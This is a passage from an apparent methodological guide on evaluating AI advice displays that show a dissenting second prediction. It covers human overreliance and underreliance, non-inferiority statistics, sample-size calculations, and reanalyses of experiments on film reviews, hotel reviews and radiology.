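In the example, users' first answers differ from the model's on 90 reviews, and the model is right on 60 of these. Suppose that 50 of the 90 are short reviews, on which the model is right 45 times, and 40 are long reviews, on which it is right 15 times. The ideal user accepts the model's answer on the short reviews and keeps their own first answer on the long ones, which gives 45 + 25 = 70 correct decisions. The model and the user's first answer were both right on another 90 reviews, so the ideal user is right on 160 of 200, or 80%. Good judgment could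 therefore add at most five points to the model's accuracy of 75%.

Guo and colleagues then split the gap between the ideal user and real users into two parts. They calculate how accurate an ideal user would be if they had to accept the model's answer as often as real users do when user and model disagree. In the example, real users shown one explanation accept the model's answer in 45 of the 90 disagreements. In the first history, those shown dissent accept it in 25.

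| | One explanation | Dissent, first history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideal user | 80% | 80% |
| Ideal user who accepts the model's answer as often as real users | 78% | 70% |
| Real users | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Reliance loss (first row minus second) | 2 points | 10 points |
| Discrimination loss (second row minus third) | 10.5 points | 2.5 points |

With one explanation, users lose accuracy mainly because they accept the model's answer on the wrong reviews. With dissent, they lose it mainly because they accept the model's answer too rarely. These results call for different remedies. The first display needs to help people recognise which predictions are doubtful, whereas the second needs to persuade them that most predictions are sound. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the ideal user's advantage over the better party alone, which is five points here, so that studies with different scales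 are easier to compare.)

Discrimination loss fell partly because of how often users accepted the model's answer. Someone who accepts it very rarely, or almost always, has fewer chances to choose the wrong cases. If users had picked 25 of the 90 disagreements at random, discrimination loss would still have fallen from 10.5 points to 5.8. Evaluators should therefore compare the observed loss with the loss from random choices at the same rate, and count only the difference as better judgment.

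The hardest step in practice is estimating what an ideal user would know. No two reviews have the same text, so the data don't directly show how often the model is right about a particular kind of review. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming the ideal user knows all the observed answers, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and learning the best choice for each group. They check the groups on held-out data and resample the decisions to measure uncertainty.

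They also leave explanations out of the ideal user's information, because an explanation adds nothing for someone who can already make perfect use of the case and the prediction. In principle, a dissenting prediction made from the same text adds nothing for that user either. But when an analyst sorts cases into rough groups, disagreement between the models may identify the doubtful cases. An evaluator who calculates the lower bound for a dissent display should therefore include the second model's answer in the ideal user's information, or the bound could understate what users could have achieved.

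Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, the model was so much better than people that even an ideal user gained little from having both answers, so the study was poorly suited to showing that a person and a model can do better together. On the law-school questions used by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted the model's answer more often than an ideal user would, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong answers to accept. If the same is true when users are shown dissenting predictions, making them more sceptical won't recover much accuracy.

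### Time, confidence and trust

Dissent gives people more to read, so evaluators should report the median time per decision along with accuracy. The median is better than the mean because a few people will leave a case open while they do something else. If users take 20 seconds per review with one explanation and 30 with dissent, and are 67.5% accurate either way, they make about 122 correct decisions an hour with one explanation and 81 with dissent. Some experiments can't measure such a difference properly. In the used-car study, for instance, participants had to view each listing for at least 20 seconds, which prevents careless answers but hides how quickly they would otherwise have decided.

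Users' confidence matters most when they can act on it, for example by passing doubtful cases to a colleague. The evaluator can ask users how confident they are with each final answer, or before and after the advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* does. Users who say they are 80% sure on average but are right 67.5% of the time are overconfident by 12.5 points. The evaluator should also report confidence separately for right and wrong decisions, because dissent that lowers confidence equally on both would reduce overconfidence without helping users choose which cases to pass on.

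Reported trust is a poor substitute for the behavioural measures. A person can rely on a particular prediction, meaning act on it, without trusting the system that made it, because trust is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with their ratings explaining about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

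Trust ratings can also stay nearly the same when behaviour changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though explanations made people switch to correct advice more often. People with higher trust were more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice, so a change in trust could raise or lower accuracy.

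## Testing whether accuracy is preserved

Reingold and colleagues took the lack of a significant difference in accuracy as support for their claim, but an ordinary significance test can't show that accuracy was preserved. The test measures how surprising the data would be if the two displays led to equal accuracy. Small or noisy samples are rarely surprising enough to rule out equal accuracy, even when accuracy does differ.

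Suppose showing dissenting predictions lowers accuracy by 5 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 11.4 points, which is roughly the value implied by the experiment's figures. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 45 people in each group would fail to detect the loss about a third of the time. With 10 people in each group, it would fail about three quarters of the time. If researchers treat a non-significant result as evidence that accuracy is preserved, a smaller experiment therefore makes them more likely to reach that conclusion when it is wrong.

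*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. It persists even in medicine, where better tests have existed for decades. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) criticizes some papers for calling a treatment "noninferior" when the result was inconclusive and nobody had set a margin.

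### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that dissent costs at least as much accuracy as the margin, and requires the data to refute it. The evaluator takes three steps:

1. Fix the margin and the confidence level before collecting data.
2. Subtract accuracy with one explanation from accuracy with dissent, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
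3. Conclude that accuracy was preserved only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

If the margin is 3 points, a confidence interval from −2 to +2 passes and one from −6 to +2 fails, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

The most detailed advice comes from two drug regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) both use a two-sided 95% interval, which gives a treatment a 2.5% chance of passing if its true loss equals the margin. Many researchers outside drug regulation accept a 5% chance, which corresponds to a 90% interval. Either interval is defensible if the evaluator chooses it in advance.

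An equivalence test also rules out a large difference in the other direction, so the interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests, one for each limit. This is too strict for testing whether dissent preserves accuracy, because a display that greatly improved accuracy would fail. It suits a claim that two displays are interchangeable, for example that a dissenting prediction without an explanation works as well as one with an explanation, and no better.

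The table shows how the tests can disagree when the margin is 3 points.

| 95% interval for the change in accuracy | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | No significant difference | Shown | Shown |
| −1 to +5 | No significant difference | Shown | Not shown |
| +1 to +5 | Significantly better | Shown | Not shown |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Significantly worse | Shown | Shown |
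| −6 to +2 | No significant difference | Not shown | Not shown |
| −5 to −1 | Significantly worse | Not shown | Not shown |
| −8 to −4 | Significantly worse | Loss exceeds margin | Difference exceeds margin |

A display can pass the non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse, as with the interval from −2.5 to −0.5. Cuzick and Sasieni describe this result in TARGIT-A, a trial of radiotherapy during breast-cancer surgery. The margin allowed a five-year local recurrence rate up to 2.5 percentage points higher than with conventional radiotherapy. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.33 to 2.09 points, so the treatment passed, although it had 24 recurrences and conventional radiotherapy had 11. With longer follow-up, the difference grew to 3.19 points. An evaluator who finds a small but significant loss should report it along with the pass, and shouldn't assume that a loss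 measured in a 15-minute session will be the same after months of use.

### What the hotel-review study could exclude

Reingold and colleagues don't report an interval for the difference in accuracy, but their other figures allow an estimate. They give the accuracy of the 45 people who worked without a model as 0.61 ± 0.017, without explaining the ±. If 0.017 is a standard error, the standard deviation of individual scores is 0.017 × √45, or about 0.114. If the groups shown one explanation and dissent varied as much and also had 45 people each, the standard error of the difference between them is:

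0.114 × √(2/45) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

The 95% interval around the estimated 1.7-point loss therefore runs from −6.4 to +3.0 points. This rules out a loss of more than about 6.4 points, but not a smaller one. A 6.4-point loss would have lowered accuracy from 59.3% to about 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing at random.

The assumption about the ± is probably right. If 0.017 were half the width of a 95% interval, the standard deviation would be only about 6 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points in accuracy among people who each judged 20 reviews with a 60% chance of getting each one right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a standard deviation of 11.5 points in its used-car experiment, where each person judged 16 cars.

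The standard error can also be estimated from the reported p-value for accuracy, 0.210. If that p-value is one-sided, as in the other comparisons, the standard error is about 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from −5.8 to +2.4. Even the more lenient 90% interval includes losses of up to 5.2 points by this calculation and 5.7 by the other, so the study would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

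### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × SD² / (margin − true loss)²

SD is the standard deviation of individual accuracy. z₁ depends on the accepted chance of wrongly claiming that accuracy is preserved (1.645 for 5% and 1.96 for 2.5%). z₂ depends on power, the chance of passing the test if the true loss is as assumed (0.84 for 80%). The table uses the hotel-review standard deviation of 0.114 and assumes that dissent has no effect on accuracy.

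| Margin | People per group, one-sided 5% | People per group, one-sided 2.5% | Chance of passing with 45 per group, one-sided 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 402 | 511 | 21% |
| 3 points | 179 | 227 | 35% |
| 5 points | 65 | 82 | 67% |

Even if dissent had no effect on accuracy, a study the size of the hotel-review experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of showing that accuracy was preserved to within 3 points.

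If dissent causes no true loss of accuracy, a study with a 3-point margin needs 179 people per group. If dissent lowers accuracy by 1 point, the study needs 402 per group, because only 2 points separate the true loss from the margin. If the loss is 1.7 points, as the hotel-review estimate suggests, the study needs about 950 per group.

Giving each person more reviews can reduce the number of people needed. Most of the variation in individual scores comes from luck on 20 hard judgments, so doubling the number of reviews would cut the standard deviation to about 8.4 points. Testing a 3-point margin would then require about 97 people per group, if they don't tire.

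### Choosing the margin

A margin of 3 points allows three more mistakes in every 100 decisions. Cuzick and Sasieni suggest setting a medical margin by considering how many additional bad outcomes per 100 patients would be acceptable. Ideally, a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers would decide. A review site could ask its moderators, hotel owners and guests.

The costs of the two errors can help. Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction costs k times as much as rejecting a correct one, and that dissent prevents x wrong acceptances per 100 cases. Dissent is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than kx wrong rejections. Since accuracy falls by the added rejections minus the prevented acceptances, the largest acceptable loss is:

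margin = (k − 1) × x

A model that is right 87% of the time makes 13 wrong predictions per 100 cases. Reducing overreliance by 11.5 points, as in the hotel-review experiment, would prevent users from accepting about 1.5 of them. If a wrong acceptance is three times as harmful as a wrong rejection, this would justify a loss of up to 3 points in joint accuracy. If the errors are equally harmful, it would justify no loss, because joint accuracy already includes the mistakes that users avoided. A team might still accept a small loss for some other benefit, such as meeting a legal duty to show contrary evidence.

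This calculation relies on a guess about how many mistakes dissent will prevent. The FDA accepts that such a benefit may justify a wider margin if the trial demonstrates it, while the EMA rejects relying on assumed advantages at the planning stage. When some errors are clearly worse than others, it is safer to calculate the expected loss per case for each display and apply the non-inferiority test to that.

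The margin also can't be larger than the benefit of the existing display. If seeing one explanation makes people 4 percentage points more accurate than they are alone, a test with a 5-point margin could pass a display that is worse than no help. The FDA illustrates this principle with the heart-attack drug reteplase. Earlier trials showed that the standard drug reduced mortality by at least 2.1 percentage points, the lower end of the confidence interval. The FDA wanted to keep at least half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out that reteplase increased mortality by 1.05 points or more compared with the standard drug.

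Keeping half of a benefit isn't always enough, though. In Lai and Tan's experiment, seeing the prediction and highlighted words raised accuracy by 21.4 points, so keeping half of that gain would allow a loss of more than 10 points. EMA warns that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. It also advises against choosing a margin because the available sample can achieve it. A team that can recruit only 65 people per group should say that it can't test a 3-point margin properly rather than switch to a 5-point one.

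### Could the experiment have shown a loss?

Two displays can seem equally good because the experiment could not detect a difference between them. Regulators call the ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity*. The FDA points out that when two drugs perform alike, it may be that both worked or that neither did.

The hotel-review experiment has this problem because seeing a single explanation had not made people more accurate than they were alone, so there was no measurable benefit for dissent to remove. A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve the problem.

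The EMA considers a trial that includes an untreated group alongside the two treatments the best design scientifically, although withholding an effective drug is often unethical. Asking volunteers to judge hotel reviews without a model harms nobody, so an evaluator has little reason to omit a group that does so. Before testing dissenting predictions, the evaluator should confirm that people are more accurate with the existing display than without it.

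Careless participants can also hide a loss. If a fifth of the people in each group answer at random, a 5-point loss among the others shrinks to 4 points overall. This makes a test for a difference less likely to find one, but it can make a non-inferiority test pass when it should fail.

Sources disagree about whether to exclude people who didn't follow the protocol. EMA wants the analysis to include nearly everyone who was randomly assigned, because exclusions can make the groups less comparable. Cuzick and Sasieni note that including people who didn't follow the protocol makes the groups look more alike, and they recommend requiring the test to pass both with and without them. An evaluator of dissenting predictions can run both analyses, and should report how many people dropped out of each group, because if impatient people give up on the longer display, those who remain may be unusually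 careful.

### People and cases

Accuracy varies between people and also between cases. An analysis can allow for this with *random effects*, which treat each person's or case's departure from the average as a draw from a wider population. The confidence interval then reflects the fact that another experiment would have different people and cases. A suitable model is:

log-odds of a correct decision = display + person + case + (display × case)

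The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The last term allows dissent to improve accuracy on some cases and reduce it on others.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used random effects for people and listings. After adjusting for the display and people's background, the variation between people was almost zero, while the standard deviation between listings was 0.929 in log-odds. If people were right 65% of the time on a typical listing, they would be right about 42% of the time on a listing one standard deviation harder and 82% on one that much easier. The experiment drew each person's 16 listings from a pool of 64, so the results didn't depend on a single short set. But the model didn't allow for displays working better on some listings than on others, so its intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about new listings.

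That variation matters most when everyone judges the same few cases. If s is the standard deviation of dissent's effect across reviews, then:

variance of the estimated difference = 2 × SD² / people per group + s² / number of reviews

Recruiting more people reduces only the variance that comes from people. Suppose dissent's effect on accuracy varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 reviews, this variation alone contributes a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 95% interval would extend at least 4.4 points on either side of the estimate even with a million participants. With 45 people per group, the interval for the hotel-review experiment would widen to between −8.1 and +4.7 points. An evaluator would need at least 69 reviews, however many people took part, to have an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin at the one-sided 5% level.

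The 10-point figure is invented, and the real one is hard to estimate from a small study. With 45 people per group, the difference on a single review varies by about 10 points by chance, even if dissent has the same effect on every review. The mixed model separates this noise from real variation between reviews. After roughly estimating each source of variation from a pilot, the evaluator can simulate the planned experiment many times and count how often it passes.

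Treating each decision as independent ignores both kinds of grouping. With about 900 decisions per group in the hotel-review experiment, assuming independence would give a standard error of 2.3 points, close to the 2.4 points calculated from individual scores. Ignoring differences between people would therefore have mattered little there, but it can matter much more in other experiments. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, then 900 decisions from 45 people would contain about as much information as 310 independent ones, and an interval that assumed independence would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

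The larger problem in the hotel-review experiment is ignoring that many decisions concern the same review. The 900 decisions cover only 20 reviews, so they provide less evidence about reviews in general than 900 independent decisions would. Reingold and colleagues used one score per person, which avoids treating decisions as independent but doesn't account for the choice of reviews either. Leaving this out can make the confidence interval too narrow, which in a non-inferiority test makes it more likely that researchers will wrongly claim accuracy was preserved.

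A mixed model usually gives odds ratios, which the evaluator must convert to percentage points before comparing them with the margin. A 3-point fall in accuracy has an odds ratio of 0.88 if it is from 60% to 57%, but 0.74 if it is from 90% to 87%.

### Two claims that need different tests

The claim that dissent reduces overreliance without reducing accuracy involves a difference in overreliance and no difference in accuracy. Reingold and colleagues tested both outcomes for a significant difference and hoped to find one only in overreliance. A larger sample makes it easier to detect a real fall in overreliance, but also a real loss of accuracy, so researchers who use this approach have no incentive to recruit more people than the overreliance test needs.

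An experiment needs about 30 people per group to detect a fall in overreliance as large as the one reported. A non-inferiority test of accuracy with a 3-point margin needs 179 per group, so the accuracy test should determine the sample size.

An evaluator who requires both tests to succeed doesn't need to correct for running two. If either half of the claim is false, the test of that half has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, so the chance that both succeed is also at most 5%. Requiring both does reduce power, since two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Planning for 90% power in each raises this to 81% and requires about 248 people per group for the accuracy test.

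Researchers need a correction when they test several displays and would claim success if any of them passed. If three displays each lose exactly 3 points, the chance that at least one passes a 3-point margin can reach about 14%. Dividing the 5% significance level by three brings that chance back to 5% or less, but raises the required sample from 179 to 255 people per group. When researchers treat a non-significant loss as preservation, the same correction makes preservation easier to claim, because a loss is harder to detect. In the hotel-review experiment, an observed loss would have to exceed 5.1 points instead of 4.0 to be significant.

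A preregistration for a study of dissent should state the margin and the reason for it, the confidence level, the main comparison, the rules for excluding people, the statistical model and the mix of cases used to calculate accuracy. The preregistered hypothesis in the hotel-review experiment had no margin, so someone who had seen the interval from −6.4 to +3.0 could choose a margin of 7 points and claim that accuracy was preserved. The EMA strongly discourages setting margins after the fact, because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence them.

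Researchers can still describe a null result accurately without a margin. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.93 points between two of its groups. It treats smaller observed differences as limits on how large an effect might be, "not as evidence of absence".

### Checklist for a published claim

1. Identify the baseline, which may be one explanation, the person alone or the model alone.
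2. Look for a margin set before data collection, and for the reason behind it. *Non-inferiority trials*, a 2016 review of major medical journals, found that articles almost always reported the margin but more than half made no attempt to justify it.
3. Find the confidence interval for the difference between the displays. Separate error bars for each group are not enough. If the paper gives only the difference and a p-value, convert the p-value to a z-score and divide the difference by it to get an approximate standard error.
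4. Compare the worst end of the interval with the margin. If the paper has no margin, decide whether a loss that large would be acceptable in the intended use.
5. Check that the model was more accurate than unaided people on the cases shown, and that the existing display improved their accuracy. Otherwise, the experiment may have had no benefit to lose.
6. Count the cases as well as the people. If everyone judged the same 20 cases, treat the result as a result about those cases unless the analysis allows dissent's effect to vary between them.
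7. Compare the share of wrong predictions in the study with the share in real use, and recalculate accuracy if they differ.
8. Check how many people each group lost to exclusions and dropout, and whether the result holds when the analysis includes everyone.
9. Count the displays, outcomes and subgroups that the researchers tested, and check which comparison they had named in advance as the main one.
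10. Look for underreliance as well as overreliance, since users may simply have become less willing to follow the model.

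## Second opinions shown on every case or only on request

Three preregistered experiments by Lu and colleagues nearly supply the condition missing from the hotel-review experiment, a dissenting prediction without an explanation. Participants saw the reference model's prediction and a second opinion, a bare label that sometimes agreed with the model and sometimes contradicted it. The experiments can therefore show the effect of contradiction alone, but not whether a dissenting explanation would help people judge which prediction is right.

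Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The reviewer's star rating determined the correct answer. The reference model was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, which makes the break-even ratio one third.

### How good the second opinions were

Lu and colleagues drew the second opinions from 34 workers who had judged the same reviews without a model and got 64% right on average. They picked the three who agreed with the model most often, three who agreed about half the time and the three who agreed least. For each review, participants saw a label from one of the three workers in their condition, chosen at random.

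The paper gives each trio's agreement with the model separately for correct and wrong predictions. The other columns below follow from those rates.

| Peers | Agreement with model | Peers' own accuracy | Dissents per 20 reviews | Dissents that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 4.7 | 43% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 10 | 27% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 14 | 26% |

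The low-agreement peers were less accurate than a coin toss. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the peers' accuracy rose along with their agreement, so the experiments can't separate the effects of frequent dissent from those of inaccurate dissent. No condition had dissents that were right more than half the time.

### Experiment 1: a second opinion on every review

In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with a second opinion from one of the three trios. With high-agreement peers, overreliance fell by 11.97 points and underreliance rose by 6.10. For the other two groups, the paper gives only a chart and standardized effect sizes (the difference divided by the standard deviation). The standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision depends only on its average rate, so the effect sizes are enough to estimate the rates.

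| Condition | Overreliance | Underreliance | Rise in underreliance per point of fall in overreliance | Change in joint accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model only | 75% | 23% | | |
| High agreement | 63% | 29% | 0.51 | −1.6 points |
| Medium agreement | 60% | 30% | about 0.5 | about −2 points |
| Low agreement | 54% | 33% | about 0.5 | about −2 points |

These rates also reproduce the paper's effect sizes for how often people followed the model overall, so they are probably close to the plotted ones. In every group, underreliance rose by about half as much as overreliance fell. At that ratio, second opinions would have improved accuracy only if the model had been right on less than about two thirds of the reviews, and it was right on three quarters.

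Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. But with about 107 people in each group, the 95% interval for the high-agreement condition runs from roughly −4.5 to +1.3 points, which doesn't rule out a loss of more than 3 points. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the main analysis treats all 8,560 decisions as independent, although they came from 428 people judging the same 20 reviews. All of the evidence on overreliance comes from only five of those reviews.

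This experiment may also share the hotel-review study's problem of testing an addition to a display that wasn't helping, which would leave little accuracy to lose. By the reconstructed rates, people who saw only the model's prediction were right about 64% of the time, give or take a few points. Unaided workers in the pilot were just as accurate.

### What people did when the peer disagreed

An exploratory analysis of individual reviews used random effects for people and reviews, so it doesn't treat the decisions as independent. For a typical person and review, its estimates imply that people followed a correct prediction 87% of the time with no second opinion and 67% of the time when a high-agreement peer contradicted it. For wrong predictions, the figures are 79% and 55%. Contradiction discouraged people from following the model about equally whether the model was right or wrong.

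Agreement from the peer didn't make people follow the model more. When the model was wrong and a high-agreement peer made the same mistake, people followed the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 79% with no second opinion. This is evidence that seeing a model contradicted on some cases may make people trust it less on others, a risk that the hotel-review experiment couldn't test. Agreement seems to have worked differently when teams answered questions with help from several AIs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that underreliance dropped substantially when the AIs gave the same answer.

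One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that people used the rate of disagreement to estimate how good the model was, then adjusted how much they relied on it in every case. The completion times are consistent with this. The median participant finished in 176 seconds, but the 20 reviews ran to more than 5,500 words, which would take over 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so most people must have skimmed. Someone who hasn't read a review can see that two advisers disagree but is unlikely to work out which one is right.

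People spent longer on each review when they saw second opinions from medium- or low-agreement peers, but not measurably longer with high-agreement peers. Those with low-agreement peers were more confident in their correct decisions than people who saw only the model. Confidence in wrong decisions didn't differ significantly between any two groups.

### Experiment 2: a human peer or another AI

The second experiment used the same reviews, model and peer labels with 516 new participants. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another crowd worker and others that it came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. In both cases, the labels came from crowd workers. They tested each stated source with high and low agreement and added a control group that saw no second opinions.

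The stated source of the second opinion made no significant difference to how often people followed the model, to either kind of error or to accuracy. This suggests that results with human second opinions also apply to second opinions from models, at least when the dissent falls on the same cases. Real models would disagree on different cases from crowd workers, a difference the study was deliberately designed to exclude.

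Underreliance rose in all four groups with second opinions, while overreliance fell significantly in only three. Accuracy fell significantly in two groups, the one with high-agreement opinions attributed to an AI and the one with low-agreement opinions attributed to a person. The paper's abstract doesn't mention these losses. With groups this large, a difference has to be about 4 points to count as significant in the test Lu and colleagues used, so the losses were probably not trivial. The test again treats decisions as independent, which makes significance too easy to reach, but the direction of the change in accuracy matches the first experiment.

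One group saw second opinions that were attributed to an AI and usually agreed with the first model, which is closest to the display a developer would build. It was also the only group in which overreliance did not fall significantly. The stated source of the opinions had no significant effect overall, so this exception is more likely to be noise than a specific reaction to AI dissent, but the result does not support building such a display.

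Lu and colleagues' exploratory analyses of both experiments suggest that the likely problem was dissent on reviews the model got right. Based on the peers' agreement rates, a participant with high-agreement peers saw about 2.7 of these misleading dissents and 2 helpful ones, while a participant with low-agreement peers saw about 10.3 misleading ones and 3.7 helpful ones. If participants had seen no second opinions on reviews the model got right, and nothing else had changed, accuracy in the high-agreement condition would have risen by about 3 points instead of falling by 1.6.

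### Whether reasons would change the result

Lu and colleagues suggest that people may need the rationale behind a second opinion to use it well. This is plausible, since a bare label gives people nothing to evaluate. But overreliance fell about as much with high-agreement peers as it did in the hotel-review experiment (11.5 points), where people also saw highlighted words. The tasks and displays differ too much for a direct comparison, but the similarity is a reason to suspect that the contradiction caused most of the fall in both.

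Experiments with language models don't yet show that giving reasons solves the problem. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved less towards a language model's guess when they also saw its arguments for both answers, and there was no significant evidence that this depended on whether the guess was right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analyses of each case to another model's predictions about income and reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether people saw them together or one after another. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, describes a study in which contrasting explanations could reduce overreliance on incorrect explanations, but the model often struggled to produce accurate counterarguments.

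### Experiment 3: second opinions on request

If misleading dissent is the problem, people might avoid some of it by asking for a second opinion only when they doubt the model. In the third experiment, 336 people saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with a button that revealed a peer's label. The labels again came from either the high-agreement or the low-agreement trio.

Most people never asked for a second opinion. In the high-agreement group, 31 people (34%) asked at least once, as did 44 people (39%) in the low-agreement group. On average, those who asked had less education and knew less about programming than those who didn't.

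People who asked for a second opinion were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. In the high-agreement group, they asked on 51% of the reviews the model got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43% and 37%. Across both groups, the difference between wrong and right cases was not significant (p = 0.086). Because the model was usually right, about 73% of the requests in the high-agreement group were about correct predictions, compared with the 75% expected if people had asked at random.

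In the randomized comparison, which counts everyone in each group, including those who never asked, the option to ask did not significantly reduce overreliance but significantly raised underreliance in both groups. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and decisions no longer took extra time.

The more favourable result comes from an exploratory analysis of the people who asked for second opinions. Lu and colleagues matched each of the 31 askers in the high-agreement group with a similar person from the control group, using characteristics reported in the exit survey and a short test of reflective thinking. Overreliance was 61% among the matched controls and 47% among the askers (p = 0.009). Accuracy was 69% among the controls and 73% among the askers, which is not a significant difference. Underreliance did not rise significantly either, and calculated from these figures it was about 21%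 for the controls and 20% for the askers.

In the same comparison, the 44 participants in the low-agreement group who asked for second opinions showed lower overreliance but higher underreliance, and their accuracy did not change significantly. So overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance only when participants requested the second opinions themselves and the peers usually agreed with the model.

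### Why askers are hard to compare

Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but participants chose for themselves whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked may already have doubted the model more, and might have rejected more of its wrong predictions even without that option. Matching on education or programming knowledge can't remove this difference, because nobody measured doubt. The control group contains people who would have asked, but the data don't identify them.

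In the third experiment, underreliance was about 5 points higher in the whole high-agreement group than in the control group. If the button affected only the third of people who pressed it, underreliance among them must have risen by about 15 points, yet the matched comparison shows no rise. Unless the gap was due to chance, either having the button available made people warier even when they didn't press it, or the matched controls differed too much from the people who did.

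An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving everyone the button and randomly deciding, for each person, whether pressing it shows a second opinion or a message that none is available. The evaluator can then identify who asks in both groups, at least up to the first request, after which people's experiences differ. Participants would need to know beforehand that requests can fail. The evaluator should still compare everyone with a group that has no button, to measure the effect of adding the feature.

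Recent experiments suggest that how often people request advice depends on the setting. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people requested AI advice substantially less often when money depended on their answers. That advice was a first opinion, but if second opinions work the same way, people might request them less often when mistakes matter more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which 69 people received a company AI's recommendation and sometimes had to take an extra step to get a personal AI's advice. Some never tried to get it, and others tried but failed. When participants saw both recommendations, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

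### Letting the system choose the cases

A system could also select the cases in which to show dissent. Lu and colleagues suggest using the reference model's confidence, so that second opinions appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, in *Doubting AI Predictions*, had proposed predicting which experts would disagree with the model and recommending them for a second opinion.

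Selective second opinions are most developed in radiology. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) used records from a deployed chest X-ray system to design a pipeline that predicts whether a radiologist will disagree with the AI and how much each finding matters clinically. Radiologists disagreed with the AI 6.5% of the time. The pipeline was expected to reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, even if 5% of the disagreements on urgent findings received a second reading. This was a retrospective calculation of workload and doesn't show whether selective display would make diagnoses more accurate.

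Disagreement between two models may be a poor substitute for disagreement with a radiologist. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-ray readings by many clinicians, three AI models disagreed with one another on 33.8% of findings, close to the 31.8% among the human readers. But the two rates differed substantially for individual conditions. A rule that shows dissent wherever a second model disagrees could therefore interrupt radiologists often, and on findings their colleagues wouldn't dispute.

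A selection rule can also go out of date. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. When the AI flagged a clot, the radiologists at first disagreed nearly 30% of the time, but the rate fell to about 13% by the second year and then roughly stabilized. A model trained on disagreements from the first months would later predict far too many.

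Evaluators of selective display need to separate the effect of seeing advice on only some cases from the effect of choosing those cases well. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a suitable design for ordinary advice. One group gets advice on all eight tasks, and the other gets it on six, with the two tasks without advice chosen at random. The advice is always correct. A version for dissent would show one group dissent on every disputed case, a second group dissent on a random half of them, and a third group dissent on the half that the selection rule picks. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the rule works better than random selection.

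### Clinicians and conflicting advice

Clinical experiments mostly study conflict between a clinician and one AI, and the largest measured effects appear among less experienced clinicians. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents made 300 evaluations of synthetic breast-imaging cases. Their patient-management recommendations were correct 84.0% of the time with concordant AI risk estimates and 67.3% of the time with discordant ones. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The percentages are consistent with an even split between advanced and early-stage residents, which would mean that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. An average over both groups would greatly understate how much bad advice harms beginners' accuracy, and misleading dissent could well have the same uneven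 effect.

Clinicians can also gain a lot from being contradicted when the AI is usually right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* had clinicians diagnose images before seeing an AI's answer. The clinician and the AI disagreed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of those cases. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and replaced 46 correct ones with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would leave them out.

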